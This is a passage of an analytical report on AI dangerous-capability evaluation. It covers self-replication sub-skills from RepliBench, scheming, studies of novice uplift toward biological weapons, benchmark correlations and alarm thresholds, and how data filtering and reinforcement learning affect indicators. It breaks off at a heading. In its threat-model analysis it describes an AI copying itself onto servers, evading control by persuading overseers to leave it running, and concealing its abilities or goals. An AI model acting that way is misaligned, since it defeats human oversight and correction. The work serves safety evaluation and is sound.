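A physical requirement is easy to mistake for an ability the model must have. Every copy of the agent needs electricity, but the agent doesn't need to be able to supply it, because any server it gets hold of already has power. To infer a necessary ability from a physical requirement, an evaluator has to assume something about what the surroundings provide. The claim is then about what is necessary in practice.

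Necessity for learning concerns how a model acquires an ability, and evidence for it comes from the training methods people have used so far. It can justify watching for a component during training. If a finished model lacks the component, that is a weaker reason to conclude that it lacks the ability, because it may have learned in an unusual order.

### Applying the test to published breakdowns

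*RepliBench* contains 20 evaluations, and the AI Security Institute has reported trends on 11 of them. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, which are skills that belong mainly to the renting branch. They were weakest at installing copies and keeping access to the machines, which every route requires.

AISI's wording on necessity is inconsistent. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes self-replication as one of the capabilities that a loss of human control would require, while the full trends report also refers to capabilities that "could contribute" to evading control. The weaker wording is better supported, because an AI system might escape effective control without copying itself, for example by persuading the people in charge to leave it running.

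OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divided the creation of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote one research task for each stage. Half of the 50 biology experts and half of the 50 students who took part had only the internet, while the rest also had GPT-4. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

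Anyone who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in that category, since failing the basic step would have prevented success later. The tasks for different stages did not build on each other, however, because the designers based each one on a different process and biological agent to avoid teaching participants anything dangerous. The five scores therefore each describe part of a different route, and nobody can combine them into an estimate for a single route. OpenAI also noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

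Anterola and colleagues used these stages, along with other sources, to build a chain of six: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. They multiply the stages' chances of success, as the milestone method does, but treat acquisition and delivery as choices between routes. Their novice uses a known agent, however, so the enhancement stage may not be necessary in that scenario. They also point out that existing tests concentrate on ideation and parts of enhancement, while formulation and delivery have no agreed tests for AI. Evaluators seem to have tested the stages that are easiest to put into written questions, which may not be the ones where a model's failure would be most reassuring.

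The table applies the four meanings to nine proposed components.

| Source of the example | Proposed component | Strongest sense in which it is necessary | What could make it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RepliBench* | Getting the weights | By definition | Counting a copy of some other model as replication |
| *RepliBench* | Paying for computing power | In practice | Breaking into a server |
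| *RepliBench* | Installing the copy | By definition | Human help, if the threat model allows it |
| *RepliBench* | Keeping a particular copy running | In practice | Making new copies faster than people delete old ones |
| AISI, on loss of control | Self-replication | In practice | Evading control without copying |
| Pistillo and Stix, on scheming | Reasoning that others can affect it | By definition | Covert habits that involve no such reasoning |
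| Pistillo and Stix, on scheming | Lying about its abilities | In practice | Hiding only its goals |
| OpenAI, on biological threats | Acquisition | By physical causation, for the stage as a whole | For any single method, another method |
| Barnett and Thiergart, on backdoors | Basic programming | For learning | Training that teaches skills in another order |

Only three of the nine are necessary by definition, and even those depend on wording. Scheming is strategic by definition, so a model that can't reason about other people's influence can't scheme. But a model could habitually conceal things without any such reasoning, and it might do just as much damage. Showing that a model can't reason this way therefore rules out scheming as defined, but not the damage from habitual concealment. An evaluator who relies on a definition has to check that it covers every form of the harm.

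Components that are necessary by definition tend to be close to the complete capability. An agent that can install a working copy of itself on an unfamiliar machine needs few further abilities, so a test of that ability is a sound basis for clearing a model but may give little warning. Renting servers is easier, and models could do it earlier, but an agent can do without it. Most useful early warnings therefore depend on components that are necessary only in practice, and evaluators have to argue separately for each actor that these components are necessary.

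### The dispute over laboratory know-how

Many assessments of biological risk have relied on one such argument. It holds that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through hands-on experience and can't easily put into words. If a language model supplies only words, a novice who uses one still lacks a necessary component.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, reject the claim that tacit knowledge is a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains their argument. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge that is relevant to a technical project but hard to put into words, so it stops being tacit once someone has expressed it. They then split the supposed barrier into separate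 capabilities and argue that a model could describe each one in words.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 with no formal scientific training, relying heavily on information from the internet. They claim that his chemical work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

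One success by an untrained person refutes the claim that no untrained person can do complex technical work, but it doesn't settle whether one could do such work in biology. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, whereas in biology a stray organism multiplies. The conversations with the models tested whether the guidance was accurate, but the dispute is about whether a novice with accurate guidance would succeed.

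Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that tacit knowledge is a barrier. She does not mention the RAND report, but she objects to definitions that reduce tacit knowledge to tips somebody could write down. She argues that some of it is personal and even unconscious, some belongs to a team and disappears when the team splits up, and some lies in how an organisation works. Novices also can't tell when an AI model's advice is wrong.

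Her best evidence comes from the Soviet anthrax programme. A production site in Kazakhstan received samples and extensive protocols from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but needed five years to produce it. The staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute came to work with them, and they then spent three more years adapting the process to the site. This is strong evidence that written instructions were not enough, but it concerns a state programme with industrial facilities, not a novice working on a small scale by a different route. She also accepts that a group could build up the missing knowledge over time. Know-how is therefore a necessary component in practice, because of the time a given actor would need to acquire it.

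Olvera takes a similar view of the present but expects the barrier to weaken as laboratories automate. Her example of the barrier is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose attempt to spread anthrax harmed nobody, even though it had an estimated $1 billion and trained specialists. A reader who had worked with DNA commented on her essay that she had exaggerated the skill involved and that the cult was unusually incompetent. The Belfer Center at Harvard, like Brent and McKelvey, thinks AI tools can already substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience.

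The most direct evidence is the 153-person trial that Musheno cites, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no technical instruction. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models. The central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

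The trial gives some support to both sides. Only nine people completed the three tasks, so the work was clearly hard for novices, with or without AI, but those nine did it without a mentor. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because of the tacit knowledge involved, yet it was the easier part, and 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the AI group managed it. DNA assembly went badly partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, which are information that can be written down. Novices seem able to pick up at least some manual skills by practising and watching videos, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial therefore casts doubt on the need for an experienced teacher, but not necessarily on the need for know-how, since the participants who succeeded may well have had it by the end.

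Hong and colleagues are cautious about drawing broader conclusions. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one process. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are also more than a year old, and far stronger ones are now available.

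Other results suggest that the barrier depends on the kind of work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. For physical work, the AI Security Institute reports from its internal studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. However, its summary gives no success rate for people without a model, and Hong and colleagues found no such relation in cell culture.

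On this evidence, laboratory know-how is not necessary by definition, and formal training is not necessary for every step. Lack of know-how is still a serious practical obstacle for most novices, especially when they must put many steps together. A developer who relies on this obstacle should therefore say which actor it would stop and when anyone last checked. Anterola and colleagues recommend treating it as an assumption with a time limit, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are already weakening it.

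Checking it requires a laboratory trial with human participants, which few developers run. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Reflection's model or a competitor's. Graders checked the plans for 14 features that a plan should have if it is to succeed in the laboratory. Nobody carried out the plans, and Reflection acknowledges that the trial measured neither tacit knowledge nor laboratory skill. The company has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

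## How correlated indicators are found and calibrated

Evaluators identify a necessary component by reasoning from a threat model, but they find a correlated indicator in data. The work is a kind of statistical forecasting and has four steps:

1. Choose a test of the dangerous capability (the target) and a cheaper or safer test that might predict it, and collect scores on both for as many models as possible.
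2. Measure how closely the two sets of scores are associated.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the target from the other test, and check it on models that played no part in the fit.
4. Set an alarm level, the score above which the developer runs the full test or stops.

An institute could, for example, give 30 models both a programming benchmark and a set of replication tests. If the programming score predicted replication well, the institute could run the programming benchmark on each new version of a model and run the replication tests only on versions that score above the alarm level.

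For dangerous capabilities, the first step is the hardest. Thousands of models have programming and knowledge scores, but few have taken any given dangerous-capability test, and most of those score near zero if the test is hard. Researchers have therefore developed these methods mainly on harmless benchmarks, so most of the evidence is about how well scores on one harmless benchmark predict scores on another.

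### The one-factor model

The simplest account of why a programming score might track replication skill comes from psychologists' work on human test results. It treats each score as a sum:

score = loading × general capability + specific skill + error

The loading measures how strongly a test depends on general capability. Specific skill is ability that helps only on that test, and error covers luck, wrong answer keys and confusing instructions.

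Suppose that all scores are standardised, so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that general capability g is on the same scale. Write a and b for the loadings of two tests, and u and v for everything else that affects each score:

x = a·g + u and y = b·g + v

The correlation between the tests is the average of x·y. If u and v are independent of g and of each other, every term that contains u or v averages to zero, which leaves a·b times the average of g², which is 1. The expected correlation is therefore a·b, the product of the loadings.

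With a loading of 0.9 for the programming benchmark and 0.7 for the replication test, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in one score that the other can predict, about 40%. A better programming benchmark would not help much, because even a perfect measure of general capability would correlate with this replication test at only 0.7. Specific skill and error make up 51% of the variance in replication scores.

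This leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single model. If a model scores one standard deviation above average on programming, the best guess for its replication score is 0.63 standard deviations above average. But if the distributions are bell-shaped, the 95% range runs from 0.9 standard deviations below average to 2.2 above.

The remainders are often not independent. Two tests that both require long sequences of commands share a skill that other tests do not need, so their correlation will exceed the product of their loadings. Each is then a better indicator of the other, and evaluators can check for this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that tests of the same skill should correlate more with each other than with unrelated tests. If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a geography quiz as with another mathematics test,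 its score is evidence of general capability rather than a skill specific to mathematics. An evaluator who chose an indicator because it resembles the dangerous task should run the same check.

### How closely benchmarks move together

Several groups have measured these correlations. Kearns reviews earlier analyses by Burnell and colleagues and by Ilić and Gignac, and adds a much larger one based on 19 reasoning tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks and included only pairs in which at least five models had scores on both.

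| Analysis | Number of models | Typical correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 0.56 (mean) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 0.73 (mean) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 0.64 (mean) |
| Kearns, after removing the effect of model size | 4,395 | 0.48 (mean) |
| Epoch AI, same subject area | 5 or more per pair | 0.79 (median) |
| Epoch AI, different subject areas | 5 or more per pair | 0.68 (median) |

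All of these are clearly positive, and Epoch AI's two figures show that a coding benchmark predicts mathematics scores nearly as well as another mathematics benchmark does. But the correlation between any two tasks can be far from the average. In Kearns's data, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Kearns argues that such factors are mostly a stand-in for model size. A standard analysis of Kearns's own data produced one dominant factor with 72% of the tasks' shared variance, while an analysis that took size into account produced three sizeable factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%.

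Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is illusory goes further than the results allow. The second analysis also rescaled the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, and rescaling them without including size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The rescaling therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. The tasks also still correlated at 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size, so something else makes models good at many tasks. Size does explain part of the correlation, which matters for early warning because an indicator that mainly reflects a model's size adds little to what a developer already knows and can't distinguish between two models of the same size.

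Epoch AI has turned the common movement into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which fits this formula to all the scores at once:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model is expected to score 50% when C equals D. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula fills the gaps by comparing models through the benchmarks they share. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, the current version uses 41 benchmarks, and there are separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

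The slope matters when choosing an indicator. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. They are equally difficult, but when the index rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark gives a clear signal near its difficulty level and almost none elsewhere, so it works well as an early warning only if that level is close to the one the developer cares about.

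What remains after the general factor is small but has a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much variance as possible. The largest component held about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

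Even a small remainder like this could matter for the copying example, because replication is an agentic task. An index that also averages in vision and mathematics might underestimate how well a Claude model can replicate.

The author describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters a lot for early warning. In a contingent world, a programming score tracks a dangerous capability only while developers happen to be improving both. The author considers Claude's uneven profile weak evidence for the contingent world.

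### Fitting a prediction

To set an alarm based on a correlation between two scores, an evaluator needs a formula that predicts one score from the other. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the approach that most later work builds on. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Finding them is expensive because researchers train a series of models of different sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used models that other people had already trained.

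They took 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built in the same way. Three principal components of their scores on standard benchmarks accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the largest alone for nearly 80%. They then assumed two relationships:

S = θ·log(compute) + ν

target score = σ(β·S + α)

S is a model's position on the three components, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's formula. Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns computing power into capability. All families share β and α, so the method assumes that two models with the same S will do equally well on the target, whoever built them and however much computing power they used. An early warning based on benchmark scores depends on the same assumption.

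Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It predicted performance on several tasks known for sudden jumps from near-chance to high scores. In May 2024 they published predictions for future models, and that September they checked them on 20 newer models, again with good results. For tasks that require working as an agent, they predicted GPT-4's performance accurately from much weaker models, and programming scores contributed heavily to the prediction. This result is the closest to a dangerous capability, but it was tested only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one benchmark and on GPT-4 alone for the other.

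Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, improve the statistics of the 2024 method, which they criticise for fitting poorly. They give each model family its own hidden set of abilities and assume that size and training data add to these abilities in the same way in every family. Their method also produces a range for each prediction, which an evaluator needs to judge how wrong the prediction might be.

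Kearns also allowed for measurement error and compared the result with Ruan and colleagues' method. For each of the 19 reasoning tasks, Kearns fitted both methods to the models in the bottom 80% of scores and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's method, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone, but the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The error of Kearns's method ranged widely between tasks, from 0.08 on questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 on questions about the order of events, so a method with a low average error may still predict a particular dangerous capability poorly.

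*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) dropped the S-shaped curve because performance on some tasks levels off or gets worse as models grow. It instead trained a neural network to predict each model's later scores from its earlier ones. On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve.

Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's "time horizon", a measure closer to the concerns of safety evaluators. It is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The R², or share of the variance that a prediction accounts for, was 0.85 for the capabilities index and had a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

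FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both scores, and Ho and colleagues do not trust the figure. For the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, R² was negative, meaning that the prediction was worse than guessing the average every time, even though most people would expect a programming benchmark to be a good predictor of how long an agent can work. The 0.85 is impressive, but it does not show how well the method would work as an early warning, which has to work for models newer than any used in the fit. Ho and colleagues chose the test models at random, so many of them were older than models used in the fit.

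### Setting the alarm level

Suppose an indicator correlates with the target at 0.63, as in the example above, and a model counts as dangerous if its target score is at least two standard deviations above average. If both scores have bell-shaped distributions, about 23 models in 1,000 are dangerous. The table compares three alarm levels.

| Alarm level on the indicator (standard deviations above average) | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
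|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 17 | 6 | 142 |
| 0.17 | 22 | 1 | 411 |

An alarm set at the same relative level as the danger, two standard deviations above average, would miss 17 of the 23 dangerous models, because most models with an extreme target score have only a moderately high indicator score. To miss only one, the evaluator has to raise the alarm for 43% of all models. These include 411 harmless models, which might be acceptable if the alarm triggers a few extra days of testing, but not if it halts training.

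Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, built a similar preference into the fit. Using data from about 7,000 models, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below for a given amount of training compute, whereas most forecasts estimate the average score. They penalised predictions 49 times as heavily for each point they were too low as for each point they were too high. Developers who worry more about misses than false alarms could use the same technique, since they need to know how capable a model might be rather than how capable the average one is.

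Zhang and colleagues fitted this boundary to earlier models and tested it on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Even on those four, a two-point error could mean that 4% of models exceed the boundary when the evaluator expected 2%. In mathematics, too many later models scored above it. The test also covered only amounts of computing power that earlier models had already used, and the models that most need an early warning will often have used more.

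### Few models, and not independent ones

Even if training methods and tools stay the same, a correlation can mislead because of which models were tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (July 2026) audited four benchmarks of agent safety and found this problem in their own results. One benchmark, R-Judge, shows a model records of agents at work and asks it to judge whether each is safe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model judged correctly correlated at 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16.

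R-Judge measures whether a model recognises unsafe conduct, which is a safety behaviour rather than a dangerous capability, but the statistical problem is the same for both. If the first nine models had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval around 0.85 would have run from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. The later figure is well below this range, so those nine models were probably unlike the rest.

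Wang and colleagues found something similar when they compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. With seven models, safety on the two benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

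The correlation also depends on the scoring rule. On the same 20 models, R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.71 when the score also gave credit for spotting unsafe records. An evaluator who tries several scoring rules and reports the best correlation will therefore find indicators that look strong by luck.

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they don't count as separate pieces of evidence. Leaving out a single developer could move the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm anywhere from −0.22 to 0.39. Cai and colleagues' mathematical guarantee holds as the number of families grows, and adding more models to the same families is not enough. In the extreme case where all members of a family were identical, Ruan and colleagues' 77 models would count as only 21. Ilić and Gignac cut their initial 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates.

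The range of models also affects the result. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models so far apart rank in the same order on almost any test, which pushes correlations up. If r is the correlation across a wide range of models, and k is the indicator's spread in a narrower group divided by its spread in the wide one, the correlation in the narrower group is

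r·k / √(1 − r² + r²·k²)

provided that the underlying relationship is the same. With r = 0.73, halving the spread reduces the correlation to 0.47. Evaluators usually have to decide about new models from a few leading developers, which is a narrow group, so a correlation based on six years of models overstates how much the indicator will help them.

One unusual model can create a correlation by itself. If nine models' scores on two tests are unrelated, and a tenth model scores five standard deviations above their average on both, the correlation across all ten is 0.71. A new model that is far ahead of its predecessors has this effect, and plotting the scores is the easiest way to notice it.

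König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, add that many possible causes of higher scores change together over time. Newer models have newer designs, and their developers have also tuned the training data more closely to benchmark tasks. An evaluator who only wants a prediction does not need to know which of these raised the scores, as long as the same cause keeps raising the target capability too. König and colleagues also cite evidence that estimating a benchmark score from a few of its questions fails for the best models, which are the ones early warnings are meant to cover.

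Direct evidence on dangerous capabilities is still thin. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. It measured hazardous knowledge, resistance to persistent attempts to get round refusals, and how usable the harmful content was when a model complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. These correlations are a reason not to use a knowledge score as a proxy for the other two measures, but 12 models are too few to establish how strong the associations are. Even if the models were independent, a correlation of 0.56 would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.86.

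### How strong a correlation should be

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest a numerical standard. They study uplift, which is people's performance on a harmful task with an AI model divided by their performance without it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that a safe substitute for a harmful task should first predict performance on similar tasks, and give an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of a sufficient result. "Out-of-sample" means that the cases used for checking played no part in the fit:

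R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and the typical error is still 87% of what it would be if the evaluator always guessed the average. Based on conventions in behavioural science, the paper's appendix recommends an even lower minimum, a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variance.

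In the example of 1,000 models, an evaluator who wanted to catch 95% of the dangerous ones would have to raise the alarm for about 84% of all models if the correlation were 0.25, and for about 60% if it were 0.5. With the R² of 0.85 that Ho and colleagues found for time horizons, the evaluator would have to raise it for about 8%.

An R² of 0.25 is therefore enough to help decide which models to examine first, but far too low to clear a model when the possible harm is severe. It also fits badly with Vaccaro and colleagues' view that a miss is worse than a false alarm, and with their advice that human trials should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. However, they offer 0.25 as an example for an early check on similar tasks, not as grounds for releasing a model. Even a higher R² would not be enough on its own, because R² averages the errors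 over all cases, and a developer mainly needs to know how large they are near the dangerous level.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so that developers would need human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is too high. The idea is sensible, but there is hardly any data for estimating the weights. Their list of public studies contains nine uplift ratios, with at most four for any one kind of task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears twice for the same kind of planning task, with a ratio of 2.1 in one study and 1.5 in the other. Four measurements this noisy are too few to estimate weights for several benchmarks and still have models left to check the result.

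## How changes in training affect each link

Evaluators learn how an indicator relates to a dangerous capability by studying existing models. The relation holds for a new model only if its developer trained it in much the same way, and developers keep changing their methods. They choose what text a model learns from, train it intensively on particular skills, let test material into the training data, and find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. Some of these changes make an indicator unreliable but not a component test, while others make both unreliable.

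### Selective training data

A developer worried about a subject can leave it out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for hazardous biology. They trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The baseline model was trained on unfiltered text.

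For the other models, the team compiled a list of keywords from documents on hazardous biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of a smaller set of instructive and specialist text used at the end of training. The weaker filter did the same to the main text, but in the smaller set it used a small classifier to identify and keep harmless flagged documents, so it removed only 4.96% of that set. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

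The team also tested the models on two stricter versions of the public biology questions from WMDP, because models can often guess the answers to the originals. The first version was still multiple-choice but dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model never saw the options side by side, and the team compared the probability it assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they also scored below the baseline, but not as far below as models that had undergone "circuit-breaking", a procedure that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. The filtered models' scores on common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology showed no apparent decline.

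An evaluator who used general knowledge as an indicator of hazardous knowledge would have made the same prediction for the baseline and filtered models, which would have been a false alarm for the filtered ones. A developer who added specialist biology text, perhaps to help drug researchers, could cause the opposite error, because the model might know far more hazardous biology than its general score suggested. In the one-factor model, selective data changes the skill specific to one test but not general capability.

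This separation probably does not work for every capability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Replication may also be difficult to filter out, because an agent installs a copy of itself with ordinary programming and server skills, and a filter that removed those skills would remove much else that customers want.

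The team also used the same models to test whether a model must have learned hazardous facts in training before it can help anyone use them. They generated 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the summary. Stored knowledge is therefore not a necessary component when somebody can supply the facts, and a model that scores low without the summary may still be able to help.

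How much this matters depends on the threat model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That argument is fair for these questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary, but it is less convincing for work that requires combining many documents, which the experiment did not cover.

The team also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text over 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards had. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' hazardous-biology scores, but it quickly undid the effect of circuit-breaking.

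A model can fail a component test because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge in a form the test does not bring out. An evaluator can look for the second case by briefly training a copy of the model on harmless text and testing it again. If the score jumps, the original failure did not justify clearing the model.

Even the filtered models' resistance has limits. The researchers note that 10,000 training steps is not much for an attacker who already has the equipment, though good data may be harder to get. No model withstood further training combined with relevant text in the prompt. The models were also small and had no training as chatbots or agents. The experiment can't rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from the remaining text.

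### Specialised training

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for success. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers this indicator an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

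oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, lists the loss of four OpenAI models next to their scores on a capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An alarm based on loss would have flagged GPT-4.5 but not o3, the most capable of the four. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

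The change also shortened lead times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. A developer who had earlier set a safety buffer of a fixed number of index points would have had only about half the expected time to act.

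In these examples, reinforcement learning improved models broadly. A developer can also use it, or fine-tuning (a shorter round of further training), to improve one skill and little else. The one-factor model gives an idea of how much this could weaken an indicator. In the earlier example, a programming benchmark had a loading of 0.9 on general capability and a replication test had a loading of 0.7, so their correlation was 0.63. Suppose that some developers now train their agents intensively to manage servers, and others do not. Replication scores would then depend less on general capability and more on this choice. If the loading of the replication test fell to 0.2, the correlation would be

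0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

Programming scores would account for about 3% of the variance in replication scores, down from 40%. An evaluator might not notice, because the programming scores would look the same. With the alarm set at 0.17 standard deviations above average, it caught 22 of the 23 dangerous models in 1,000. If the alarm stays at that level and there are still 23 dangerous models, it would now catch about 14 and miss nine.

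A fall to 0.2 would take a very large change, however. Suppose specialised training adds an amount to each replication score that is unrelated to general capability and has variance T, on a scale where the original scores had a variance of 1. The new loading is then

0.7 / √(1 + T)

If specialised training varies between models as much as the original scores did, T is 1, the loading is about 0.5 and the correlation is 0.45. T would have to be about 11 to bring the loading down to 0.2. Moderate differences in training would therefore weaken this indicator without making it useless.

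A test of a necessary component remains more reliable than a correlated indicator, because specialised training does not remove the need for that component. But passing the test may become weaker evidence of danger. If many developers train agents to install software, for example, many harmless agents will pass a test of installing software. Lead time can also change, because a developer who trains an agent on a long task from start to finish may teach it several components at once, and a gap that existed in earlier models could disappear.

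OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks without human help between 1 August and 18 October 2026. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. Writing such code is closer to what an agent would have to do to install a working copy of itself, though a company's production code has to meet higher standards. Someone who judged the agents' ability to install copies of themselves by their monitoring score could have badly overestimated it.

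These figures show a wide gap between skills in the same line of work, but specialised training may not have caused it, because writing the code may simply be harder. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone.

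### Training on the test

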